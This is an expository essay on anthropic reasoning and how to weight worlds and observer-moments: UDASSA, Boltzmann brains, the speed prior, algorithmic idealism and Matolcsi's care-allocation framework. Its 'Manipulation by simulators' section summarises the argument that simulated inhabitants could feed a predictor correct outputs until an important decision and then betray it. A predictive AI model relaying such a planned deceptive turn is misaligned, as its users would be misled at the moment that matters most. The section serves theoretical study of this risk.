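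SIA multiplies each world's weight by its population, so the total can be infinite even if the weights themselves have a finite sum. Suppose world n has a weight of 4⁻ⁿ and contains 2^(2ⁿ) observers. The weights add up to 1/3. Multiplied by the populations, they become 1, 1, 4, 256 and about 4.2 million for the first five worlds. They keep growing, so the total that SIA has to divide by to get credences is infinite. Such populations have short descriptions, because a short program can repeat a step 2^(2ⁿ) times. An agent therefore needs weights that also shrink within each world, from one observer-moment to the next.

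### The universal distribution

Shrinking weights need not favour simple worlds. An agent could rank worlds by how dramatic they are and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The best-known proposal instead ranks worlds by the length of the programs that produce them. It grew out of work by Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin.

It uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Imagine feeding it random bits, each chosen by tossing a fair coin. The universal distribution gives a string x a weight equal to the probability that the machine outputs x:

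m(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p that outputs x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Every program marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another, and the weights add up to at most 1. The shortest program usually contributes most of the sum. If its length is K, the weight of x is roughly 2^(−K). A string of a million ones has a large weight because a short loop can print it, while a typical record of a million coin tosses has no program much shorter than itself.

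Solomonoff used these weights for prediction. Someone who has seen 0101 compares the weights of 01010 and 01011 to predict the next bit. If a computer could in principle simulate the process behind the data, the predictions eventually approach the correct probabilities.

No program can calculate the weights exactly, because there is no general method for finding out whether a program that has printed nothing so far ever will. The distribution also gives no weight to worlds that no computer could simulate. *Problems with the Universal Distribution* (Finney, 2005) takes up a challenge from Dai about halting oracles, devices that could always find out whether a program will print anything. The distribution gives them a probability of zero, which is hard to justify unless we are certain that they cannot exist. If the weights measure care, an agent that uses them is indifferent to everyone in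 a world with such a device.

Random events pose little difficulty for this weighting. Recording 100 fair coin tosses takes 100 bits, so each possible sequence gets 2^(−100) of the weight of the world where the tosses happen, but the 2^100 sequences together keep the whole weight. A run of 100 heads gets a little extra because it has a shorter description. A reader of a 2011 post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that we should therefore see such runs too often. Christiano replied that after a long random record, a sudden change to "always heads" is as unlikely as a sudden change in the laws of physics. If describing the change takes 20 extra bits, a world with the change has about a millionth of the weight of one where the coin stays fair.

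### From worlds to observer-moments

UDASSA applies the universal distribution to observer-moments. The name combines "universal distribution" with "absolute self-selection assumption", the idea that you should regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, Dai first proposed it on the everything-list and later gave it up for UDT, and Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. Hal Finney described it on the list in *UD + ASSA* (2005).

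Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* suggests that the programs which contribute most to the weight of observers like us have two parts. One part creates a universe, and the other finds the observer in it and outputs that observer's experience. The weight of an observer-moment is then about

2^−(bits to specify the world + bits to locate the moment in it).

Suppose Ana's world takes 400 bits to specify and her present moment takes another 150 to locate, while Ben's world takes 380 bits and his moment takes another 180. Ben's world is simpler, so it has about a million times the weight of Ana's. But specifying both world and moment takes 560 bits for Ben and 550 for Ana, so her moment has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of his. If the weights measure care, sparing Ana a headache matters as much as sparing 1,024 people like Ben. If the weights measure belief, and Ana and Ben have exactly the same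 experience, each should be about 99.9 per cent confident of being Ana.

In Sleeping Beauty, specifying either result of the toss takes one bit, so the two worlds have equal weight. The answer then depends on how the program locates an awakening. The table gives three possibilities, with the weight of the Monday awakening after heads set to 1.

| How the program locates the awakening | Monday after heads | Monday after tails | Tuesday after tails | Credence in heads | Heads, once it is Monday |
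|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the date, with equal bits for each day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| By the date, with one extra bit for Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| By listing Beauty's awakenings, with one bit to choose between them if there are two | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

UDASSA therefore gives the same answer as SIA in the top row and as SSA in the bottom row. An exact answer would combine every possible way of locating her, giving shorter programs more weight, but nobody knows which programs are shortest. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with ten people in rooms numbered by primes, some of whom wear hats with singing pigeons on them. SIA and SSA immediately give all ten the same credence, but to apply UDASSA we would need to know whether primes, hats or pigeons give the shortest program for locating each person.

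### What simplicity explains

Christiano wrote in 2011 that UDASSA had serious shortcomings but was the only account of anthropic reasoning he would feel comfortable using for a real decision, partly because it can handle infinite universes. Suppose locating the k-th observer in a universe takes about 2 log₂ k bits, which is enough to write down the number k and mark where it ends. That observer's weight is then proportional to 1/k². On this scale, the first ten observers have a total weight of about 1.55, and infinitely many have only about 1.64.

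This also restrains the presumptuous philosopher, who would favour a universe with infinitely many observers over one with ten by only about 6 per cent. However, the tenth observer counts for a hundredth as much as the first, even if their lives are identical. Carlsmith, who accepts that UDASSA has some advantages, points out that the restraint depends on this inequality. If locating each observer takes nearly the same number of bits, observers count more equally, but the philosopher is again enormously confident.

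UDASSA does not require the designer to choose a reference class, but the program that locates an observer may contain one, as the bottom row of the Beauty table shows. A designer who chose that program because it gave the desired answer would in effect be choosing a reference class.

The theory also offers an explanation of why the world looks orderly. If an experience contains a million bits of unrelated detail, a program that lists them directly needs about a million bits, which gives the experience a weight of about 2^(−1,000,000). If the experience arises in a lawful universe that takes 600 bits to specify, at a place that takes 400 bits to locate, its weight is about 2^(−1,000). Most of the weight of experiences as rich as ours should therefore come from lawful universes. The theory does not explain why we are observers at all. Carlsmith asks why he is not a quark, which should be easier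 to locate in the language of physics than a person. Finney admits that the principle seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, and considers only things about as complex as ourselves.

Christiano treats the Born rule similarly. A program that locates someone in a quantum universe needs a rule for selecting a branch. Selecting by squared amplitude is simple, because the squares always add up to the same total, and it fits everything we have observed. A program that switched to another rule tomorrow would be longer. As critics replied, this argument gives a reason to expect the Born rule to continue but does not derive it. On this account, the rule is part of the best description of our experience, like the other laws of physics.

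Christiano counts descriptions to weigh a thick computer that is sliced into two thin ones. A computer two atoms thick contains two layers, either of which a program could point to, so it has twice the weight of a computer one atom thick, and cutting it in half doesn't change the total weight. Dai objected that a simulated person would then have to be indifferent between moving to the thinner computer and tossing a coin for survival. Another reader suggested a program that finds the computer once and follows it through time. Losing a layer would then hardly affect the weight, but splitting into two working computers would divide it. The effect of thickness on weight therefore also depends on how the program locates the computer.

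### The cost of unequal weights

Any finite measure over infinitely many identical people must favour some of them. Carlsmith objects that UDASSA does so for trivial reasons, even when there are only a few people. He imagines copies of Joe in numbered rooms, and a program that picks one by giving the room number in binary. On a machine that uses three symbols, each extra symbol in the program divides the weight by three. Room 10 is 1010 in binary, which is three symbols longer than 1, so the Joe in room 1 gets 27 times the weight of the Joe in room 10.

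Suppose Joe wakes once in room 1 and once in room 2, without knowing which is which. His credence in room 1 is 75 per cent. He accepts a bet that pays $30 if he is in room 1 and costs $70 if he is in room 2, because he expects to gain $5. But he accepts it in both rooms, so he loses $40 in total. If the weights measure care instead, he avoids this mistake about where he is, but he has to treat a small pleasure in room 1 as more important than a serious injury in some distant room, which Carlsmith compares to a prejudice. The shortest real program probably would not use room numbers, but it would still need some feature to tell the Joes apart.

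Dai gave up UDASSA for a different reason. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (Dai, 2007), a scientist has uploaded you to a computer and will support your family if you guess correctly whether a ten-sided die landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 copies of you before you answer. Your observer-moments have a total weight of 91 × 1/10 if the die landed on 0 and 1 × 9/10 if it didn't, so your credence in 0 should be 0.91. But Dai would guess "not 0", because that gets your family support in nine tenths of the universes, by measure, while guessing "0" does so in only one tenth.

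Finney agreed about the guess but replied that you could still be right to think you are one of the 91. Dai answered that if we ignore this probability when we choose, we may as well consider only the measures of the outcomes we care about. The example works because the family receives one payment no matter how many copies answer. It is a good argument against using the weight of your own moments as a universal guide to action, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should use the universal distribution to weigh the moments of other people, such as the family.

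### The choice of machine

A program's length depends on the machine that runs it. One universal machine can imitate another using a translation program, so changing machines multiplies or divides a weight by at most some fixed factor. If the translation program is 100 bits long, that factor can be about 10^30. One could also design a machine with Ben's world built in, so that only 10 bits are needed to specify it. His moment would then take 190 bits, far fewer than Ana's 550.

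For prediction, evidence can usually make up for a bad choice. If a false theory starts with an advantage of 100 bits, but the true theory gives each observation twice the probability that the false one does, the two are equally probable after 100 observations. But Carlsmith notes that a finite error is little comfort to someone with too few observations to correct it. Evidence also can't change the relative probability of theories that predict the same observations, such as an ordinary universe and a perfect simulation of it.

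The difficulty is worse for a caring measure because no observation can show that Ana should count for more than Ben, so evidence never reduces the machine's effect on the weights. Restricting the choice to "natural" machines does not help much, because we would need another standard of simplicity to choose the machine, and the distribution was supposed to define simplicity.

### Boltzmann brains

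A Boltzmann brain is a brain that forms by chance from randomly moving particles, with false memories. Most last only a moment. If the universe continues forever after its stars have burned out, and these brains never stop forming, they will vastly outnumber ordinary ones. An agent that gave equal weight to every observer with its experiences would conclude that it was almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. It would then have no reason to trust the physics that led it to this conclusion.

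Matolcsi at first thought UDASSA solved the problem. If a brain has N atoms, the wait for a chance copy is roughly exponential in N, so it takes on the order of N bits just to write down when the copy appears. N is so large that all these brains together would have almost no weight.

A commenter then found a shorter program, which locates the ordinary you and then searches the later chaos for the first exact copy. The search instruction takes a fixed number of bits, however long the search lasts. If that number is 20, the Boltzmann brain has about a millionth of your weight, which is far more than 2^(−N). Matolcsi accepted the correction. The commenter added that some machines would need fewer bits to find the Boltzmann brain than the ordinary person, and that no further observations could remove that advantage.

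The correction leaves most decisions unchanged, since an agent can do very little for its Boltzmann copies. In a second argument, Matolcsi lets programs specify probability distributions over moments instead of single moments. A distribution that covers an immense stretch of time will include many Boltzmann brains, but nearly all of them experience noise. One limited to the first 100 billion years contains mostly ordinary observers. Seeing an orderly world is therefore very strong evidence for the shorter period. This argument depends less on how the search instruction is written, but it still works only if the shorter period starts with a reasonable weight.

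### Becoming easier to describe

Under UDASSA, agents can increase their own weight by making themselves easier to locate. Matolcsi, developing an example from a forum comment, imagines a civilisation that builds the largest golden obelisk in the universe. Suppose there are about a trillion civilisations, and it takes 40 bits to pick one from a list. If "the one with the largest obelisk" takes only 15 bits, the builders multiply their weight by 2^25, or about 34 million. Their enjoyment of a party held beside the obelisk would then count for more by the same factor.

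Other civilisations have the same incentive, so each tries to build a larger obelisk than its rivals. At first the race may do some good by moving weight from bare rock to inhabited planets, but after that civilisations mostly take weight from each other. Agreements could limit the race, though Matolcsi expects some civilisations to break them. The obelisk example is a joke, and he thinks a real race would more likely involve a huge calculation with a short description, such as finding very late digits of pi.

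His other example, which he calls world-summoning by writing, draws partly on Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Mathematicians design a world with endless time and resources, and add complete copies of people's brains to its program. The program is so long that the world has almost no weight, and nobody could run it on a computer in a universe with limited resources. So people print the program and cover the galaxies with copies. A short program can now simulate our universe, find the most common text in it and run that text. The designed world therefore gains significant weight, although nobody in our universe has run it.

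Both examples follow from the definition, even if the agents make no mistakes. They are especially strange if weights measure how real a moment is, because printing a text would then make a world more real. If weights instead measure how much the agent cares about a moment, the agent can refuse to count descriptions that someone has shortened on purpose, but a designer who adds this exception is no longer using the universal distribution alone.

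### Manipulation by simulators

The universal distribution may also be open to manipulation when an agent uses it to predict the world. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's account of an argument by Christiano, starts from the fact that the distribution does not depend on how long a program runs. Suppose you want to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate our universe and read off the typing. Another could simulate a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours, and read off whatever they choose to output. If the simpler universe takes sufficiently fewer bits to specify, the second program may be shorter.

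Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a few simple rules, shows how little code such a universe might need. Xu estimates that about 16 bytes could specify the rules, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and a cell whose state serves as the output. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range. By comparison, he thinks it takes at least a million bytes to describe the situation of someone using the distribution for an important decision.

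The inhabitants could work out that the state of certain cells affects predictions elsewhere. They would simulate universes where somebody relies on those predictions, and output correct answers until an important decision came up, then output whatever led to the decision they wanted. Their program needs no extra code for this betrayal because the inhabitants plan it themselves. They could also concentrate on users whose machine gives the inhabitants' universe a short description. Xu guesses that such users might be found in one universe in a million to one in a billion, which would let the inhabitants devote far more of their influence to each.

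The inhabitants would need to control an output that a short program reads, and have enough computing power to run very detailed simulations. Xu replies that some universes may have vast computing power, and that the argument requires only one suitable universe. The simulators' efforts might also cancel out if they want different things, but a single simple universe could dominate any particular decision. Manipulation therefore remains possible, but these replies don't show that it is likely, because the estimates of program length are rough and nobody knows how much computing power the simulations would take. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* holds that the worry does not depend on Solomonoff's method. If so, replacing the universal distribution would not be enough to remove the worry.

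### Schmidhuber's speed prior

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which also penalises programs that take a long time to run. As Matolcsi describes it, the prior adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. Each doubling of the time then adds one bit, so a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps has a weight of about 2^(−ℓ)/t.

This does help with Boltzmann brains. The commenter's shortcut needs few bits to write, but the program has to run until a chance copy appears, which takes time exponential in N. The logarithm of that time adds on the order of N bits again, so the copy's weight becomes negligible.

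The speed prior helps less with simulators. A universe that takes a trillion times as long to produce the same output loses only 40 bits, and it may save more than that by having simpler laws. Matolcsi doubts that the speed prior stops the obelisk race either. Aliens who lived 6 billion years after the Big Bang would have about a one-bit advantage over us, which we could overcome with a bigger obelisk. World-summoning would still work because the printed program already contains the brains, so their happy lives can begin almost as soon as it runs.

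Another commenter objected that a program might have to simulate the very distant future to find the largest obelisk. Matolcsi replied that locating an ordinary human already requires simulating billions of years. A penalty on long simulations that was severe enough to prevent the race might also favour theories in which the world began yesterday.

### Algorithmic idealism

UDASSA assigns weights to separate moments but does not specify which moment follows which. Dai pointed out that if someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow, UDASSA can assign weights to the three people who result. But you cannot use it to decide whether to expect to remain the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

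In *Realism about the external world*, McQueen and Müller (2026) debate a theory meant to answer such questions. Müller, a physicist, defends algorithmic idealism, the view that "self states" are the basic things, rather than worlds. A self state is a pattern that contains everything about you at one moment, including memories you are not conscious of. McQueen, a philosopher, believes in an external physical world.

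In the simplest version of the theory, your self state is a finite string of bits, x, and you gain one bit at a time. The chance that the next bit is b is

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x),

where P is a normalised form of the universal distribution. For UDASSA these weights say which moments count for more, but here they are the chances of what happens to you next. Müller shows that your experience may come to look as if you lived in a lawful world. For a world whose statistics take K bits to specify, the probability of this is at least 2^(−K), so simple worlds are favoured. The theory counts as predictions only results that hold for every universal machine, which mostly concern long strings. It therefore avoids some of the arbitrariness of UDASSA's weights, but it seldom supplies definite numbers.

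Suppose somebody scans you tonight and runs many slightly different copies of you on a computer. Physics can describe all the copies but doesn't determine which one's experiences you should expect. Müller's rule is that you should expect the continuation that compresses best when combined with your present state. Under this rule, you should expect to wake up in some kinds of simulation and not in others, and the number of copies doesn't determine which. This version of the theory assumes that you never forget, so it can't yet handle the Sleeping Beauty problem.

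The same rule gives Müller's answer to the Boltzmann brain problem. Your self state may have representations in both ordinary brains and Boltzmann brains, but he denies that you are one of these brains and just don't know which. You can still ask whether your next experiences will be orderly or chaotic. On his account, order is more likely because no short rule makes both your orderly past and a sudden change to chaos typical. The improbability of each particular chaotic sequence would not be enough to show this, since there are a great many of them. Müller concludes that you should expect ordinary life to continue however many Boltzmann brains exist, and that cosmologists cannot reject a theory merely because it predicts too many of them.

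McQueen objects that a self state includes more than conscious experience. In one of Müller's own examples, an insect's nervous system registers the edge of a table before the insect is aware of it, which makes a fall predictable. A Boltzmann brain's outer layers might register the surrounding chaos, making its disintegration predictable too. Müller replies that almost all Boltzmann brains are not significantly correlated with their surroundings, because the two arise from independent fluctuations. This is a reasonable point about physics, but it relies on what most such brains are like, and the theory was supposed to make counting them irrelevant. Under the theory, your future depends on whether your full self state contains traces of chaos, and you cannot inspect all of it.

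McQueen also asks what the probabilities are probabilities of. If a self moves from one state to another like a soul, then after surgeons divide a brain between two bodies, it would go to one body and leave the other without a self. If selves are only collections of connected states, something has to connect those states, and the theory has no physical space or time that could do it. Müller answers that both people are conscious after the operation, and that "what will happen to me next?" needs no further definition of "me". He compares this to quantum theory, which makes successful predictions although physicists disagree about what its probabilities mean. But repeated public experiments support quantum theory's probabilities, and Müller concedes that he cannot in general appeal to such tests for his own theory. Both agree that more work is needed on what the probabilities mean and on how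 an agent should make predictions when it knows only part of its own state.

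## Weighting worlds by personal judgement

An agent that treats its weights as a measure of care can choose them itself instead of taking them from a Turing machine. In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed a view that keeps the universal distribution's preference for simplicity but denies that this preference describes anything real. On this view, no mathematically possible world exists more or is more likely than another, and Garrabrant gives simple worlds more weight because he cares more about them.

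Garrabrant explains this through an imaginary conversation about creatures that evolve in Conway's Game of Life. One speaker hopes that the creatures will live long and happy lives, and still hopes so after learning that nobody is simulating them any more, because the rules of the game still determine what would happen to them. If the rules took millions of bits to describe, the speaker's hope would be much weaker. The speaker cares most about simple worlds and therefore prepares for simple things to happen, which the speaker considers the same as expecting them. The speaker also rejects the question of why we find ourselves in a simple world, because calling this unlikely would require a measure of how likely each world is, and on this view there isn't one.

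### Lives in complicated worlds

A world that takes 20 more bits to describe gets about a millionth of the weight. Some readers thought this unfair to people who live under complicated laws of physics, since their lives could be just like ours.

Dai replied that one can get the same weights while caring about everyone equally. Suppose an infinite string of bits specifies each world, and every string counts equally. A 10-bit program that ignores the rest of its string accounts for 1 in 1,024 of all strings, and a 30-bit program for about 1 in a billion. The simpler world then has about a million times as many copies, so it gets more weight even though every life counts the same. Garrabrant reasons similarly but doesn't speak of "more copies", because both collections are infinite. One could match each copy of the simple world with a million copies of the complicated one, or the other way round,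 so there is no fact about which collection is larger until one chooses a measure. Dai's version makes the weights look fairer, but it still depends on the decision to count strings and on the programming language.

In *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, Fallenstein (posting as Benya, 2014) agrees that a multiverse without a measure is the most reasonable hypothesis, but thinks Garrabrant's discount is too steep. If a bell rang and a voice told everyone on Earth that they live in such a multiverse, and it took 100 bits to add this event to an otherwise lawful world, that world would lose all but about one part in 10^30 of its weight. Someone who used these weights would rather spare one person a headache in the world without the event than spare a billion billion people a headache in the world with it. Fallenstein would give a world with a single disorderly event only somewhat less weight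 than a world with none.

The difference affects what Fallenstein thinks people should do now. If reality fluid exists, understanding it may matter a great deal. One could act as if it exists until something obviously disorderly happens, and only then act as if it doesn't. With Garrabrant's weights, this is a bad plan if there is no reality fluid, because it leads to the right actions only in disorderly worlds, which hardly count. With Fallenstein's weights, those worlds hold much of the value, so the plan loses little if there is no reality fluid and could gain a lot if there is.

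Garrabrant suggested that the intuition might come from diminishing returns. A million copies of one good thing seem worth less than a million different good things, but this may not apply to worlds that never interact. Fallenstein answered that the point was instead that a world with one strange event still seems fairly simple, even though its shortest program is long. I find no formula in either position that could settle this, because the two disagree about which kind of simplicity matters.

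Dai also warned, in a comment on Benya's post, against treating the universal distribution as a standard people ought to follow. Its original appeal was that it could stand in for whatever prior turns out to be right. If a program of K bits can compute someone's weights, the universal distribution gives every world at least about 2^(−K) times the weight that person gives it, though this guarantee is weak when K is large. A human brain holds a finite amount of information, so an agent that used the universal distribution would look fairly reasonable to us, but Dai worried that it would still have the wrong values.

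Kokotajlo, another commenter, objected that people can defend any theory by choosing suitable values. Suppose a man believes that a teapot orbits between Mars and Jupiter. If the universe is big enough, some of his copies live in solar systems with such a teapot, and he can say that he cares mainly about them. Garrabrant conceded that nothing objective separates this man's position from his own, but compared the case to morality. He thinks killing is bad, but his thinking so does not make it bad. Kokotajlo then imagined two groups of physicists who use different measures of simplicity and so prepare for different results from a huge collider. After the experiment, the group that had prepared for the wrong result could say that it had made no prediction and had merely turned out to live in a more complicated world.

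This is the lottery objection applied to science. Defenders of Garrabrant's view chose the weights to fit ordinary experience, so that fit does not support the view, though the objection does not refute it.

### Matolcsi's framework

Matolcsi agrees with Garrabrant that the weights express care, and asks why they should then be mathematical. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, he compares a preference for simple worlds with a preference for dramatic ones and finds them about equally compelling. He suspects that simplicity appeals to us because we have already seen how well simple laws of physics work. If a voice from a burning bush convincingly explained that this was the most just of all worlds, he would not want to reply that he had already decided to care only about simple ones. He therefore wants to start with a wide range of weightings and let observation narrow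 them.

He calls the result Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. The agent has a collection of distributions, each of which spreads a total weight of 1 over worlds and the moments in them. Each distribution D also has a weight of its own, w(D), and these add up to 1 as well. If S(D, f) is the average goodness that policy f achieves under D, on a scale with a fixed maximum of 1, the agent picks the policy with the highest value of

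Σ w(D) S(D, f), summed over the distributions.

For example, one distribution might cover all points in space and time, with a discount of 1 per cent for every billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose it has a weight of 0.02, and a policy fills an extra thousandth of space with joy for the billion years that begin 13 billion years after the Big Bang. That period has about 0.0088 of the distribution's total weight, so the policy adds

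0.02 × 0.001 × 0.0088 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁷

to the agent's score. Filling all of space with joy for all time would add 0.02, the most that this distribution can contribute.

Matolcsi first pictured the distributions as members of a parliament bargaining with one another, but found no case where bargaining improved on adding up the scores. If the distributions don't depend on what the agent does, one can also combine them into a single caring measure of the usual kind, by multiplying a moment's weight under each distribution D by w(D) and adding the results. The framework is then a way to construct such a measure from separate judgements.

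### From 0.1 per cent to 99 per cent

Matolcsi gives only about 0.1 per cent of his care to distributions that favour mathematically simple worlds. The rest goes to what he calls mystical distributions, which favour worlds that are dramatic, beautiful, good, bad or easy to understand. He nevertheless concludes that about 99 per cent of his influence on what he cares about is in worlds that are roughly as they seem, with simple physical laws.

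He reaches this figure by asking what somebody who sees a lawful world can affect. Such a person affects simple worlds directly. To affect the most dramatic world, he needs a stranger story, for instance that a deity there raises its heirs in a world that looks simple and will later bring them out. Matolcsi gives stories of this kind 0.1 per cent too, and divides by four because they are contrived. His influence through the mystical distributions is then

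0.999 × 0.001 × ¼ ≈ 0.00025,

compared with 0.001 through the simple ones. That is 20 per cent of the total. Two further adjustments reduce it to 1 per cent.

| Step | Mystical share | Argument | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | 99.9% of care | Simplicity is one attractive weighting among many | The 0.1% for simple worlds |
| The world looks simple | 20% of influence | An agent mostly affects worlds where agents see what it sees | The second 0.1%, and the division by four |
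| We live at a crucial time | 10% | If the world is as it seems, people alive now have unusual power over the future | The halving |
| It is unclear what would help | 1% | One can hardly plan for a deity with unknown aims | The final reduction |

Matolcsi admits that he made up the numbers. He points out that the initial 0.1 per cent hardly matters because it appears on both sides of the comparison. With 0.01 per cent in both places, the share after the second step is still 20 per cent. But the result depends heavily on the two figures being equal. When a commenter asked why they should be, Matolcsi answered that both reflect how odd it is to value simple physics, whether a person or a deity does so.

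A simulator could have other reasons to choose simple laws, such as the computing power that complicated ones need. If the stories about simulators and deities deserved 1 per cent, with no further penalty, the mystical share after the second step would be about 91 per cent. Reducing the odds by the same factors as before would then lower that share to about 29 per cent. The argument that observation moves influence towards lawful worlds is sound, and an agent with fixed weights can learn by the same reasoning, but the figure of 99 per cent is a guess.

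Matolcsi's best idea for the remaining 1 per cent is to become wiser and more virtuous, in case somebody gives him power in a very strange world. He says that in practice he should perhaps call his grandparents a little more often.

### A fine-tuned universe

Matolcsi tests the framework on a version of the presumptuous philosopher's problem. Two theories seem equally good, and both predict a million worlds, one for each value of a physical constant from 1 to 1,000,000. Under theory A, every world can support life, while under theory B only one can, and the theory doesn't specify which. Scientists measure the constant in our world and get 343,551, and the problem is how someone should then bet on B.

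SIA gives B a probability of about one in a million. Matolcsi finds this too extreme, because good evidence that life needs a very particular constant would then hardly count. His own answer uses six distributions. The broadest has a weight of p, and each theory also gets a smaller distribution of its own, because the difference between the theories is fundamental. The other three are versions of these that include only inhabited worlds, and he gives them half weight.

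| Distribution | Weight | Part the agent can affect | Part where B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All worlds of A and B | p | 0.5p | Almost none |
| All worlds of A | 0.1p | 0.1p | None |
| All worlds of B | 0.1p | Almost none | Almost none |
| Inhabited worlds of A and B | 0.5p | 0.5p | Almost none |
| Inhabited worlds of A | 0.05p | 0.05p | None |
| Inhabited worlds of B | 0.05p | 0.05p | 0.05p |
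| Total | 1.8p | 1.2p | 0.05p |

The table assumes that people in all the inhabited worlds make linked decisions, so together they can affect everything except the lifeless worlds. B accounts for 0.05/1.2 of what they can affect, so Matolcsi bets as if B had a probability of 4.2 per cent. If life can never fill more than a tiny part of any universe, only the three distributions over inhabited worlds matter, and the figure becomes 0.05/0.6, or 8.3 per cent.

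Now suppose theory B had said in advance that 343,551 was the only value compatible with life. People who measured a different value face a different decision, so the agent's choice is no longer linked to theirs. The agent can affect only about a millionth of each distribution except the last, which it can affect completely. By these weights, it should bet on B at odds of about 43,000 to 1.

| Method | Bet on B if it names no value | Bet on B if it names 343,551 |
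|---|---|---|
| SSA, with all inhabitants in the class | 50% | 99.9999% |
| SIA | 0.0001% | 50% |
| Matolcsi's weights | 4.2% or 8.3% | More than 99.99% |

The framework falls between SIA and SSA because it mixes the values behind them. An agent that used only the broadest distribution would bet like a follower of SIA. An agent that gave equal weight to the inhabited worlds of A and those of B, and none to anything else, would bet like a follower of SSA. An agent that cares about average welfare also bets this way in Armstrong's anthropic decision theory.

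A drawback of the mixture is that it gives the one inhabited world of theory B as much weight as about 43,000 inhabited worlds of theory A combined. Garrabrant's critics complained that he valued people less for living under complicated physics. The mixture is open to a similar objection, because it values people less when their theory allows more of them.

### What the limits prevent

No distribution can contribute more than its own weight, whatever the agent discovers. If space turned out to contain a hundred times as many stars as Matolcsi thought, a distribution with 2 per cent of the weight would still have 2 per cent.

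This helps with Boltzmann brains, which dominate distributions over very long periods but almost never see an orderly world. Suppose such distributions have 99 per cent of the weight and narrower ones have the other 1 per cent. Suppose also that agents who see order can affect only 10^(−12) of the score of the long-period distributions, but a thousandth of the score of the narrower ones. Their influence through the narrower ones is still about 10 million times as great, so they should act as if they were ordinary people. Without a limit, an infinite number of Boltzmann brains could outweigh everything else.

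The limit also blocks Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies religious belief. Matolcsi estimates how much of his influence depends on an existing religion being true. He starts from the 20 per cent above and divides it by 100, because the story of a God who sends prophets but otherwise stays hidden is very specific. He divides by five because most religions say little about the far future, where he thinks his actions matter most, and by three because they leave out much of what he values. The result is about 1 in 7,500, which he rounds to 1 in 10,000. An infinite reward can then add no more than 0.0001 to his score, so he will not accept a greater loss elsewhere to get it.

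These figures are also guesses, and the limit does not keep the initial weight small. Matolcsi accepts that people with different values could reasonably give religion more weight.

### Suffering and averages

Matolcsi's framework suggests that even a strict negative utilitarian, who wants only to reduce suffering, can have reason to prefer a settled universe to an empty one. Suppose that a cruel civilisation fills half of all quantum branches with people who suffer, and that humanity could settle the other half. If humanity dies out, everyone alive is suffering. If humanity fills its own branches with an equal number of people who don't suffer, the proportion of living people who suffer falls to a half. A distribution that covers only living beings therefore favours settlement, although settlement helps none of the victims.

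Matolcsi calls this the "weirdest conclusion" of the framework and the one he is least comfortable with. He tentatively accepts it, provided that humanity would cause clearly less suffering than the average civilisation, and he is very unsure whether it would. He also thinks one could defend using only distributions over physical space and time, under which adding happy people does not change the weight of existing suffering. But without the distributions over inhabited worlds, his bet on theory B falls back to about one in a million when the theory does not specify a value. A negative utilitarian who accepts his answer to the fine-tuning problem but rejects this conclusion has to explain why averaging over inhabited worlds should not also apply to suffering.

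### Judgements that a designer would have to write down

Matolcsi rules out the obelisk race by fiat. He thinks any formal definition will be open to such tricks, so some judgement is unavoidable. This is a sensible reply for a person, but it leaves the boundary between tricks and acceptable actions unclear. Settling empty branches to improve an average also moves weight away from those who suffer. Matolcsi notices the similarity, but says only that the obelisk seems sillier.

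The results also depend on how we divide the distributions. His main rule is that the two parts of a split distribution should together weigh less than the whole. Suppose we split theory B into two versions and give the inhabited worlds of each an extra distribution of weight 0.02p. This obeys the rule but raises the bet on B from 4.2 to 7.3 per cent without any new evidence.

Matolcsi's conclusion about the Large Hadron Collider depends heavily on which divisions seem natural. Technical faults delayed the collider before it first ran, and some people wondered whether it would have destroyed the world. On that theory, anyone still alive after an attempt to start it must be in a branch where it failed. This resembles the case where theory B names the constant, but Matolcsi thinks a fault with a 1 per cent chance is hardly any evidence of danger. If the collider were deadly, most surviving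 civilisations would be ones that had worked this out and never built it. A distribution limited to worlds where people did build it would support the opposite answer, but he gives that distribution very little weight because it seems specific and unnatural. He would begin to reconsider only after a long run of failures with a combined chance of about one in a billion.

Matolcsi acknowledges that he could adjust the weights until he got the answer he wanted. He proposes that other people apply the framework to new puzzles and compare their conclusions with his. Agreement would be encouraging, though people with similar intuitions might agree without the framework.

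A person can leave the weights vague, as Matolcsi does, and treat them as a rough guess at what they would endorse after much longer reflection. A program that has to compare two policies needs either numbers or a procedure for getting them. If its designer writes down a fixed list of distributions, the list is a formal definition, and by Matolcsi's argument somebody will find a way to exploit it. If the program instead defers to human judgement, the designer has to specify whose judgement counts and what the program should do until those people decide. Matolcsi advises keeping as many options open as possible in the meantime. This takes less detail to specify, but the program would still need weights whenever keeping one option open meant closing another.
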